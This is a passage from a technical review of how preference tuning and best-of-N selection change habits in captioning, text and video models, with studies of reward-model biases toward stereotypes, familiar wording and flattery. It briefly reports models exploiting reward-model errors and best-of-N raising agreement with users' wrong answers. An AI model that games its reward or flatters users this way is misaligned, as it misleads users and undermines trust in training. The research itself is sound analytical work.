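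The average reward determines whether tuning strengthens or weakens a habit only when the pressure is low enough. In this example, tuning reduces guessing slightly when λ is below about 0.1 and increases it at any higher pressure. At λ = 5, insulting captions have almost disappeared and mild guesses have become much more common, so the total share of guesses rises from 30% to 75%.

A few very good captions without the habit can have the opposite effect. In an example with the same structure as one from Shapira and colleagues, every caption with a guess scores 1, while 95% of plain captions score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 3. Captions with a guess therefore score 0.85 higher on average. At λ = 1, a 30% habit rises to 37%. But it falls to 13% at λ = 2 and to less than 0.1% at λ = 5, because tuning shifts most of the probability to the excellent plain captions.

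It is therefore risky to rely on the average gap at λ = 10, a value developers have used. It would be better to compare the average weights $m_1$ and $m_0$ at the intended pressure, or at least to check whether the highest-scoring captions show the habit. A few rare captions can dominate these averages too, so an estimate at high pressure needs a very large sample.

Raters' choices also may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. If most raters prefer caption A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four outputs in which $B$ is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They also prove that a large enough lean prevents this reversal. Suppose that neither the raters' preferences nor the reward model's predictions are more lopsided than 90 to 10 on any mixed pair. An average log-odds of 0.41, equivalent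 to a 60% lean, then guarantees a positive gap if the predictions are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

### Best-of-N selection

The corresponding result for best-of-N is

$$\text{share after}-\text{share before}=N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is a caption's rank by reward, expressed as the share of the model's captions that score no higher. This formula describes the procedure itself, whereas the reweighting formula describes an optimum that training may not reach.

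Only the ranking of captions counts here, and not the size of the differences. If every caption with a guess outscores every caption without one, best-of-4 returns a guess unless all four candidates lack one. A 30% habit then rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, whether the difference in scores is 0.01 or 10. If every guess ranks below every plain caption, the habit falls to 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. (In reality the two groups overlap, because scores also vary for other reasons, and a small gap then has a small effect.)

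Best-of-N is also weak against near-universal habits. If 99% of a captioning model's captions contain a guess, the chance that all 16 candidates contain one is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%. In that case, even a reward model that always scores captions without guesses higher has none to select.

Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N to test the predicted direction on text assistants. They took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer or disputes the assistant's first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They scored all the answers with a public reward model and sorted the questions by which kind of answer had the higher average score. Then they let a different model answer freely and applied best-of-N. As N increased, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on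 the others.

Part of this result follows from the test's design, because the same reward model did both the sorting and the selecting. The test is still informative because scores for answers that one model wrote to order predicted what would happen to another model's ordinary answers. The averages predicted the right direction despite the possible reversals just described. The test provides less evidence about whether agreement itself earned the reward, since the instruction to support the user may also have made answers warmer or more confident. It also can't show how closely PPO or DPO follows the theory.

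### Preference collapse

When a modest majority of raters prefers one response, the tuned model can come to favor it almost every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which the model virtually ignores what a minority of raters prefer.

One of their examples is a request to suggest a drink. Suppose 70% of raters prefer coffee to tea. As with the two office captions earlier, standard tuning reproduces the raters' split if λ is 1 and the reference model suggests both drinks equally often. At λ = 10, the model suggests coffee more than 99% of the time, and it would still do so 98% of the time if only 60% of raters preferred coffee. With no penalty, the model always suggests coffee, even if only 51% of raters prefer it.

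A lopsided reference model can also cause collapse, even with a perfect reward model. If the reference model suggests coffee 99% of the time and tea 1%, and 70% of raters prefer tea, tuning at λ = 1 raises tea from 1% to only about 2%. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model very often gave one answer in a pair nearly all the probability. The reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. They suspect that answer length is the cause, since each additional word makes a particular answer less probable.

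That finding is about individual answers and doesn't apply directly to habits, because a habit covers many captions. A habit can have a total share of 30% even if any two captions differ in probability by a factor of a thousand.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that collapse is the correct solution to the training objective, not a failure of the algorithm. A better optimiser would therefore only reach it more reliably, and a developer who wants to avoid it has to change the objective. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety. Their first version sometimes produced gibberish, including one answer that kept repeating the word "thank", so they applied the new term only to outputs that are reasonably likely under the reference model. In their experiments, the restricted version reduced the mismatch between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's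 by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

Matching the split in raters' preferences is a sensible goal for drinks but a doubtful one for unwarranted inferences. If 40% of raters prefer the boss caption, the model shouldn't necessarily write it 40% of the time, because their preference doesn't make the image better evidence for the guess. A collapse onto the plain caption would be an improvement. But collapse follows the majority, so the same pressure would make the guess nearly universal if 60% of raters preferred it.

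### Where real training departs from the theory

Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model trained on unlimited data and a tuned model that reaches the exact optimum. They acknowledge that deployed systems have neither. They also note that a model may exploit errors in its reward model, which could change the predicted effect.

Strong pressure may narrow a real model's outputs even more than the formula predicts. A neural network can't represent every possible set of probabilities, so it may be unable to reach the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies tasks in which each output is either valid or invalid, and argues that strong pressure drives the model towards repeating a single valid output, which is easy for a network to learn. If something similar happens with captions, what happens to a habit depends on whether the repeated caption shows it, and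 the average gap hardly matters.

DPO on a fixed set of pairs can also fall far short of the change the theory predicts. Chen and colleagues trained three models, the largest being Llama 2 7B, on a well-known set of human preferences. They looked at pairs in which the reference model gave the rejected answer the higher probability. In the run they describe in most detail, with Pythia 2.8B, DPO had reversed the order in fewer than 10% of these pairs when the loss on held-out data was lowest.

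According to the odds rule, reversals should be much easier. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected output 100 times as likely as the chosen one. At λ = 10, the exact solution reverses their order if just over 61% of raters prefer the chosen output. Chen and colleagues show that for DPO to do the same, the loss on that pair must fall from 0.69 at the start of training to below 0.49. If the rejected output is a million times as likely, which is quite possible for long answers, the loss must fall below 0.22, and training usually stops before it gets that low.

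These are small, older models, and counting reversals understates the change, because a model whose odds go from 100:1 to 2:1 has changed a lot without a reversal. Still, the finding is a reason to expect DPO to remove less of a strong habit than the odds rule predicts.

The mix of pairs can also affect what a model learns. In theory, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, comparing some pairs more often than others doesn't change the learned scores. But *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with a less flexible model, in which the relative number of comparisons determines whether DPO learns the desired preference, the opposite one or nothing at all. The example already assumes unlimited data, so a developer who collects few mixed pairs can't assume that a larger dataset with the same proportions will fix the problem.

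*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO can't deliberately promote good outputs that are missing from the pairs, however low the loss gets. DPO can also shift probability to outputs that the reference model would never produce. This can't happen under the exact solution, where any output that has zero probability in the reference model stays at zero. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) notes that the same holds for reinforcement learning with a penalty computed on the model's own new outputs.

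Finally, DPO can change a habit through pairs that aren't mixed. The exact solution gives each output its own multiplier, but a real network uses the same weights for all outputs. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair also made answers similar to the chosen one more likely. With many pairs, these side effects interfered with one another. A model needs some spillover to apply what it learned from one set of photographs to new ones, but spillover can also change the model in ways that no rater chose.

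*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes an attempt to make models refuse unsafe requests more often that had the opposite effect. The researchers built preference pairs from the models' own answers, and for more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for the smaller Gemma-2B-IT. A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how this can happen. When a model was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", lowering the probability of "Never" also lowered that of "No", because the two answers are similar, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

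Two captions that both guess a job are an example of such a pair. Under the odds rule, they carry no information about guessing and should not change the habit. With DPO, they might reduce the guessing or replace "boss" with another guess, and the developer couldn't tell from the raters' choices which to expect.

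## Whether raters and reward models favour the habitual description

Whether preference tuning strengthens a description habit depends on what raters choose and what reward models score highly. Most of the evidence comes from text assistants and concerns related tendencies, such as a preference for familiar wording or for stereotypes. Some of it applies to captions better than the rest.

### Familiar text

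Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters choose familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this typicality bias. The idea comes from psychology, where experiments have found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. To measure the bias, they split the reward into parts:

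$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the output's actual usefulness, the logarithm measures how predictable it is under a language model, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the more predictable of two equally useful outputs gets the higher reward.

The main estimate uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They used two base models (language models without later tuning) to compute each answer's average log-probability per token (a word or part of one). A regression then used these values to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, each with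 a standard error of 0.07. An answer that is one standard deviation more predictable than its rival gets the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. A clearly written answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, so raters may have had good reasons for some of that 59%. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports a broader check on four preference datasets, in which five base models gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. That check doesn't control for quality at all, and in one of the datasets GPT-4 made the choices.

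Putting this reward into the exact solution for preference tuning gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\lambda\alpha}\;e^{\lambda r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}$$

The bonus for predictability raises the reference model's probabilities to the power $1+\lambda\alpha$. Suppose there are only two equally useful descriptions, and the reference model produces the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. At power 2 the ratio becomes 36 to 16, so the first description's share rises to 69%. At power 3 it rises to 77%.

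The estimate of 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output, so 0.57 must first be divided by the number of tokens. For a 12-token caption, this gives about 0.05. At λ = 10 the power is then about 1.5, which raises a 60% share to 65%. Using 0.57 directly would give a power of 6.7 and a share of 94%. The corrected effect is even smaller for long answers.

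Typicality bias also doesn't favour every habit. Suppose the reference model writes "A boss talks to a worker" 30% of the time and one plain caption 70% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 cuts the boss caption to 16%. But there are usually many ways to word a plain caption. If the 70% is spread evenly over ten wordings, each has 7%, and the same calculation raises the boss caption from 30% to 65%. So a minority habit can gain from typicality bias if it is always worded the same way.

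### Stereotypes and pronouns

One can test which of two texts a reward model favours by comparing the scores it gives them. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, did this for 16 dedicated reward models and 11 models tuned with DPO, which have an implicit reward.

One of their tests uses StereoSet, a dataset of short contexts with three possible continuations. After "He is an Arab from the Middle East", for example, one continuation calls the man a pacifist, one calls him a probable terrorist, and one is about a dog. Of the 16 reward models, 12 reliably scored the gender stereotype above its opposite, and none did the reverse. The counts were the same for occupation stereotypes. For race, seven models favoured the stereotype and seven favoured its opposite.

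The models lean towards stereotypes, sometimes only slightly. The five that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in depth chose the gender stereotype in 52% to 67% of pairs. An overall score can also hide these leanings. Skywork-8B chose the stereotype in 51% of all pairs, which looks neutral, but it did so in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% of those about occupations, compared with 43% for race and 40% for religion.

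The other gender test uses WinoGender, a set of sentences that each mention someone with an occupation and another person, as in "The engineer told the client that she would be late". The researchers changed only the pronoun and compared the scores. Six reward models favoured the male version, four favoured the female version, and six showed no reliable preference. ArmoRM-8B chose the female version in 51% of pairs, close to an even split, but on StereoSet it chose gender stereotypes 67% of the time, the highest rate of the five.

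The two results are compatible because StereoSet measures how often a model prefers the stereotype, while the WinoGender score measures how often it prefers "she" to "he" across all occupations together. A model that always scores "she" higher for nurses and "he" higher for engineers can therefore get a WinoGender score of exactly zero. One that always scores "he" higher gets the worst possible result, even though half of its choices may go against the stereotype. In half of the WinoGender sentences, the pronoun doesn't refer to the person with the occupation.

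StereoSet's continuations differ in several words, so one may score higher just because it reads more naturally. Scores on both StereoSet and WinoGender also depend on the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the text, between 9% and 32% of WinoGender decisions changed, and Skywork-8B's preference for the male version fell from 73% to 61%.

They suggest that gender preferences mostly arise by chance in individual training runs, since the direction varies between models. This explanation fits the WinoGender results, but it fits the StereoSet results less well, where 12 models lean in one direction and none in the other.

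StereoSet is the more relevant test for guessed jobs, but it covers only part of the problem because both of its meaningful continuations make a claim about the person. A reward model that scores "he is the boss" above "she is the boss" will push guesses towards the stereotype, but that preference doesn't show whether the model would score either guess above "two people are talking".

A reward model can also avoid stereotypes for an unwelcome reason, such as preferring irrelevant sentences. InternLM2-7B, which did best on StereoSet overall, scored the irrelevant sentence above the stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, whereas the other four models chose the relevant sentence in 87% to 95%. With the explicit instruction, InternLM2-7B behaved like the others, and its advantage on stereotypes disappeared. Developers also cannot rely on a high leaderboard rank to avoid stereotypes. Across 24 models,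 a higher score on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, was associated with weaker racial and religious stereotypes, but not with weaker gender stereotypes.

### What reward models bring with them

Reward models could lean the same way because they learned from similar comparisons, or because they started from similar language models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) suggests that their leanings have some shared source. Elle gave seven older reward models 493 questions from American opinion surveys, turned their scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of people. How closely the percentages matched people's answers overall depended mostly on the model, but the groups ranked in a similar order of closeness for each model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were with people from the American South and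 people with less formal education.

This may reflect the models' values less than it seems to. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the answers produces nearly even percentages, which will most resemble the answers of whichever group is most divided. Of the five models also tested on StereoSet, two favoured stereotypes, while three were about equally likely to choose the stereotype, its opposite or the irrelevant sentence, which looks more like weak language understanding than fairness. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group did not reliably bring their answers closer to that group's opinions, and it made two of the five more likely to favour stereotypes.

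*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that starting points matter. The study had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to 54 questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about personal achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The underlying language models' word probabilities showed the same difference before any preference training.

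To rule out differences in the comparisons, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap mostly disappeared, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Another team's pair of models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's training method deliberately preserves the original model's language abilities.

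These experiments measured values rather than description habits, but the mechanism should apply to both. If the SFT model has learned that men in suits are usually bosses, a reward model copied from it starts with the same association, and there may be too few mixed pairs to correct it. The habit can then influence the result through both the reference model and the reward, even if raters don't prefer it.

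### The same answer for different people

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model scores the same answer differently depending on whom it is for. They wrote pairs of prompts that should have the same right answer and differed only in whether they mentioned a black or a white person, or a woman or a man. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers kept the answers that would need no change in wording for the other group, and a newer Skywork reward model scored each of these under both prompts.

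The identical answer scored higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons, and higher under the male prompt in 73.8%. This looks like a serious bias, but most of it can't affect training. Suppose the reward model adds a constant $c(x)$ to every answer to prompt $x$. In the exact solution, the constant appears above and below the line and cancels:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda(r(x,y)+c(x))}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\lambda(r(x,y')+c(x))}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y')}}$$

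Best-of-N is also unaffected, because adding the same number to every candidate's score does not change which one wins. So is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method Demir and colleagues used, which samples several answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. The constant would matter if a developer compared scores across prompts, for example by keeping every answer above a fixed score as a new training example. More of the answers to white and male prompts would then be kept.

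The more troubling result is that the size of the shift depended on which prompt the answer was written for:

| Change in score when the prompt switches | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the black or female prompt | Constant part | Own-prompt bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From black to white | +0.331 | +0.153 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| From female to male | +0.379 | +0.088 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

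The constant part is the average of the two shifts, and the own-prompt bonus is half the difference between them. The bonus doesn't cancel, because it changes which answer scores higher under a given prompt. In the race example, switching to the white prompt raises the scores of answers written for that prompt by 0.18 more than it raises the scores of the others. At λ = 5, the odds of getting an answer written for the white prompt rather than one of the others would be about 2.4 times as high under the white prompt as under the black one. Demir and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO training with this reward model increased the differences between a small language model's answers to the two groups.

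For captions, the photograph serves as the prompt. If every caption of a man scores half a point higher than every caption of a woman, that does no harm. But if adding "boss" to a caption raises the score more for a photograph of a man than for one of a woman, tuning will widen the difference between the groups. A useful audit would therefore compare how much the word raises the score across photographs, and ignore the average scores.

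### Typical pictures

Some reward models score how well a picture matches a text. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether these models score a typical but incorrect picture above a correct one. In one example, the text describes an animal by a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a much more typical animal, but shows the branch incorrectly. Their benchmark also includes pictures of objects and people. For people, "typical" means fitting a common association between a social group and something like wealth or intellect.

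This table gives the share of pairs in which each method chose the correct picture:

| Method | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 56% | 51% | 54% |

CLIPScore measures the similarity between a picture and a text, while PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward learned from human preferences. A method that overlooked the branch and had no other preference would be right about half the time. CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 do much worse, so they seem to favour the typical picture. ImageReward and GPT-5 are right close to half the time, which could mean that they favour it less strongly or just that they can't check the detail. A control in which the typical picture is the correct one would help to distinguish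 these explanations.

The people in this experiment did far better than reward models trained on other people's choices, which suggests that the bias need not come from raters. However, these raters had an easy task, because they were asked which picture matched the text and the typical picture contained a visible mistake. Usually nothing in a photograph contradicts a guess that someone in it is a boss, so a rater who would reject a picture with the wrong number of branches may still accept that guess.

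The test also keeps the text fixed and varies the picture, while caption tuning does the reverse. A method that favours typical pictures for a given text may well favour typical text for a given picture, but Roy and colleagues didn't test that.

### Model judges

Developers increasingly ask a language model which of two outputs is better. Earlier work found that such judges give predictable text higher scores than human raters do. Preference tuning makes a model's own writing more predictable, so it might also make the model favour predictable writing more strongly when it acts as a judge. If so, each generation of models would give the next higher scores for more conventional writing.

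In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) looked for this in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, by testing the base model and each later training stage. The models' short stories did become more predictable with training. Surprisal per token, measured by a base model from the other family, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and about 24% to 25% for Zephyr, and nearly all of the drop came during supervised fine-tuning.

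The models hardly changed as judges. When they were asked which story was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point. The study used only ten story prompts, so this result is somewhat uncertain, but an increase of much more than 5 points is unlikely even for the pairs that differed most.

Judges may still favour predictable stories, even though later training added little to that preference. For an average pair, the OLMo-2 base model already leaned towards the more predictable story by about 2 points, while Zephyr's judges leaned slightly the other way. The HelpSteer estimate implies a lean of about 6 points among human raters for the same difference in predictability. The judges' leans are hard to interpret because the two stories in each pair came from different training stages, so a judge that seems to favour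 predictable stories may just favour stories from better-trained models.

The wording of the question made a much bigger difference. When asked which text was "better", every judge reliably chose a story over the same words in random order. When asked which was "more creative", both base models still reliably chose the story, but none of the trained models did, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. A developer who asks a model judge for the "more natural" or "more vivid" caption should first check how that word affects the judge's choices.

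### Bias from raters and bias from the reward model

If a reward model favours a habit, either the raters favoured it too or the reward model added the preference. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to distinguish these two cases for five features of assistants' answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to have more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three votes per pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

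People slightly disliked these features, but a strong reward model favoured them. On average, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. Across all five features, reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs.

The average covers very different cases. Reward models strongly favoured lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of pairs. In the comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one of two answers had a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, so this bias comes mainly from people. For jargon, the corresponding figure was only 54.4%, yet reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the test pairs. Here the reward model seems to have added most of the bias, perhaps because jargon often appears in answers that are good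 for other reasons. Reward models favoured flattery about as much as people did, but general language models used as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The people who judged the rewritten pairs did not label the training data, and some of the labels in that data came from models. Part of the reward models' apparent bias may therefore come from differences between the two sets of judges.

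The same method would work for unwarranted inferences, and would be simpler to apply. A developer can change only "boss" to "man" in a caption and show both versions to raters and to the reward model. Suppose that raters choose the guess in 45% of such pairs, but the reward model's scores correspond to choosing it in 60%. Because tuning follows the scores, by the odds rule at λ = 5 a habit that starts at 30% would rise to 76%, although the raters' own preferences would have cut it to 14%. The developer would need to retrain the reward model on more pairs that differ only in the guess. Telling these raters to be stricter about guesses would not address the main problem, because they already reject the guess more often than they choose it.

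## Experiments on captioning and video models

Tuning a model on a reward that favours a stereotype should make its outputs more stereotyped. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this on captions in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*. Their reward was CLIPScore, which measures how well a text matches a picture.

They first checked CLIPScore itself for gender bias. They collected 92,049 photographs covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects, and paired each with two captions that differed only in gender, such as "a woman who is reading" and "a man who is reading". They called a concept biased if CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score reliably more often for one gender than for the other. By this definition, 54.86% of the concepts were biased, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For example, CLIPScore was better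 at recognising women than men when they were washing, and men than women when they were praying.

Next they tuned FIBER, a captioning model already fine-tuned on COCO. FIBER wrote five captions for each photograph, and an algorithm called minimum risk training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. On the researchers' own photographs, the share of captions with the wrong gender rose from 6.3% (confidence interval 6.07% to 6.52%) to 6.8% (6.58% to 7.03%). The intervals don't overlap, so the increase is small but probably real.

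They also tuned FIBER on COCO, with three different rewards:

| Reward | Gender errors | CLIPScore | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 1.4% | 75.4 | 128.6 |
| CLIPScore | 1.6% | 77.6 | 130.9 |
| CIDEr | 1.2% | 75.3 | 142.2 |
| CLIPScore + CIDEr | 1.3% | 76.6 | 143.4 |

The COCO differences are too small to mean much. The intervals for 1.4% and 1.6% overlap almost entirely, and their width implies a test set of about 2,300 images, so the increase is about five captions. The decrease with CIDEr is no larger. The paper calls the increase significant in its text but doesn't mark it as significant in its results table.

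CIDEr measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with human captions of the same image. Those captions usually contain the right gender word, so a model that copies them should make fewer gender errors. But CIDEr also rewards guesses that the writers share. If three of five writers call a man a boss, a caption with "boss" scores higher than one with "person". It may even score higher than one with "man", because CIDEr gives extra weight to phrases that are rare across the dataset. A CIDEr reward could therefore correct gender words while preserving the unwarranted inferences that writers share. In the COCO test, the gender labels also came from human captions, so they have the same kind of source as the reward.

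Qiu and colleagues recommend adding CLIPScore and CIDEr, and found no biased concepts when they did. The test made this result almost automatic, because the reference caption always had the correct gender word. CIDEr therefore always scored the correct caption higher, usually by a much larger margin than CLIPScore could give the wrong one. In their worked examples, changing the gender word changes CIDEr by 0.28 and CLIPScore by 0.03. The combined score also requires human captions for every training image.

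CLIPScore comes from CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text rather than on human choices between captions. The experiment supports the claim that a biased reward leads to a biased captioning model, but it can't show whether raters' preferences would produce such a reward.

### From image choices to video generators

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced gender and ethnicity from people's choices between images, through reward models trained on such choices, to video generators tuned with those reward models. The study is about who appears in short videos generated from text, not how people are described. A video generator also has less freedom than a captioning model, because it has to give a person some appearance, while a caption can say "person" when the gender is unclear.

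The study used 42 verbs that earlier research had linked to a gender or an ethnic group, including "bake", "lift", "pray" and "sweep". Each verb went into a fixed sentence such as "A person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen". There were 42 prompts without an ethnicity and 294 that named one of seven ethnicities, and each generator made ten videos per prompt. Three vision-language models labelled the person in 16 frames from each video as a man or a woman and as a member of one of the seven groups. Each video was assigned the most common gender and ethnicity labels across frames and models.

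The gender score is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total, so a score of 0.5 means three men for every woman. The shares of men below are converted from these scores, averaged over the prompts that named an ethnicity but not a gender.

#### Choices and reward models

The human choices came from two public datasets, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, in which people picked one of two images made for the same text. Cai and colleagues looked at pairs with a man in one image and a woman in the other. In HPDv2, people favoured the man for 18 of 26 verbs. In Pick-a-Pic, they favoured the woman for 11 of 18.

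This is weak evidence that either group of raters had a general preference. If the direction for each verb were decided by a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as the one in HPDv2 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the one in Pick-a-Pic about 48% of the time. The study also reports a preference for white people, at 43% in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the images raters chose from showed white people.

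To test the reward models, the researchers used the image generator FLUX to make pictures of men and women doing the same things. The reward models scored each picture against a text that said only "person". HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2, scored men higher by 0.60 standard deviations on average. PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored women higher by 0.12, and HPSv2.1, whose training data is unreleased, scored them higher by 0.10.

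All three reward models started from CLIP, which already scored women higher by 0.07. Only HPSv2.0 differs reliably from CLIP on average, so the evidence that preference training added an overall gender bias comes from that model alone. Its bias is also much clearer than the bias in the choices it learned from.

#### Before and after tuning

The researchers then tuned one generator, VCM-VC2, with each reward model. They also built two reward models with known and opposite biases, using 2.94 million pairs assembled from the FLUX pictures. Each pair showed a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. One model learned to score the man higher in every pair, and the other the woman.

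| Reward model | Bias towards men, in standard deviations | Men in the videos after tuning | Change in the odds of a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 90% | – |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | × 2.4 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | ÷ 5.8 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | ÷ 4.2 |
| Built to favour men | +1.53 | 98% | × 5.1 |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 65% | ÷ 4.9 |

In all five cases, the share of men moved in the direction of the reward model's bias. This is the best evidence so far that preference tuning can strengthen or weaken a bias depending on the reward, because the generator and the training method stayed the same.

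The size of a reward model's bias poorly predicted how much tuning changed the odds. HPSv2.1 had the smallest bias of the five but changed the odds the most. One possible reason is that the bias test used FLUX's pictures, while tuning depends on how the reward model scores the generator's own videos. Men and women in those videos may differ in image quality, clothing or framing, any of which may affect the score.

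Both purpose-built reward models changed the share of men by a factor of about five in odds, although one moved it by 8 percentage points and the other by 25. This fits the odds rule, under which a share that starts at 90% has little room to rise.

A reward that always favoured women still left men in about two thirds of the videos. Cai and colleagues chose not to train a gender-neutral reward model, arguing that it would reinforce the existing imbalance. By the odds rule, a neutral reward would keep the share of men at 90%, which is still unbalanced. Cai and colleagues suggest that the right mixture of the two kinds of pairs could produce balanced videos, though finding it would take some trial and error.

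The match in direction should also hold for captions, because the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on the kind of output. The sizes probably won't carry over, since a tuned captioning model can also switch to neutral words.

#### Generators that others had tuned

Results for two existing pairs of generators are less clear. InstructVideo, tuned with HPSv2.0, showed men in 76% of videos, compared with 74% for the untuned ModelScope, a difference that could easily be chance. T2V-Turbo-V1 showed men in 92%, a statistically reliable increase from VideoCrafter-2's 88%. But one of T2V-Turbo-V1's rewards was HPSv2.1, which on its own had cut the share of men in VCM-VC2's videos to 61%.

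T2V-Turbo-V1's other rewards may have outweighed HPSv2.1. VCM-VC2, a faster version of VideoCrafter-2 trained partly on another model's outputs (distillation), already showed men in 90% of videos before any preference tuning, so the increase may also have little to do with preferences. Knowing one of a finished generator's reward models is therefore not enough to predict which way its bias moved.

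Most of the bias towards men was there before preference tuning. In WebVid-10M, a video dataset the researchers examined as a source of the generators' behaviour, men made up about 45% of the people with a recorded gender in videos of these activities. The untuned generators showed men in 74% and 88% of their videos. The researchers suspect that the excess comes from the image generators that the video generators were built on.

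#### Problems with the labels and the ethnicity scores

Cai and colleagues report that tuning with HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 made white people less overrepresented in videos for prompts that don't mention an ethnicity. The score for white people, defined as their share minus one seventh, fell from 0.64 to 0.37 with HPSv2.0 and to 0.43 with HPSv2.1. This drop seems to be an artefact, because the reported score for Middle Eastern people after tuning with HPSv2.0 is −0.37, and no group can score below −0.143 under that definition.

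The published numbers are consistent only if the baseline is one divided by the number of groups that appeared at all. That number was four before tuning, two after tuning with HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1, and five after tuning with PickScore. Under that assumption, white people appeared in 89% of the videos before tuning, and in 87%, 93% and 88% after tuning with HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, respectively. Their share barely changed, which agrees with the study's separate measure of diversity, where none of the three changes was statistically reliable.

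Using models to label people adds uncertainty. Three researchers checked 400 videos, and the models' labels matched the researchers' majority view in 99% of videos for gender but only 83% for ethnicity. The models also had to choose between "man" and "woman", even for someone seen from behind. A model that uses the activity as a clue, as captioning models do, may label an unclear figure as a woman in a kitchen and as a man on a climbing wall.

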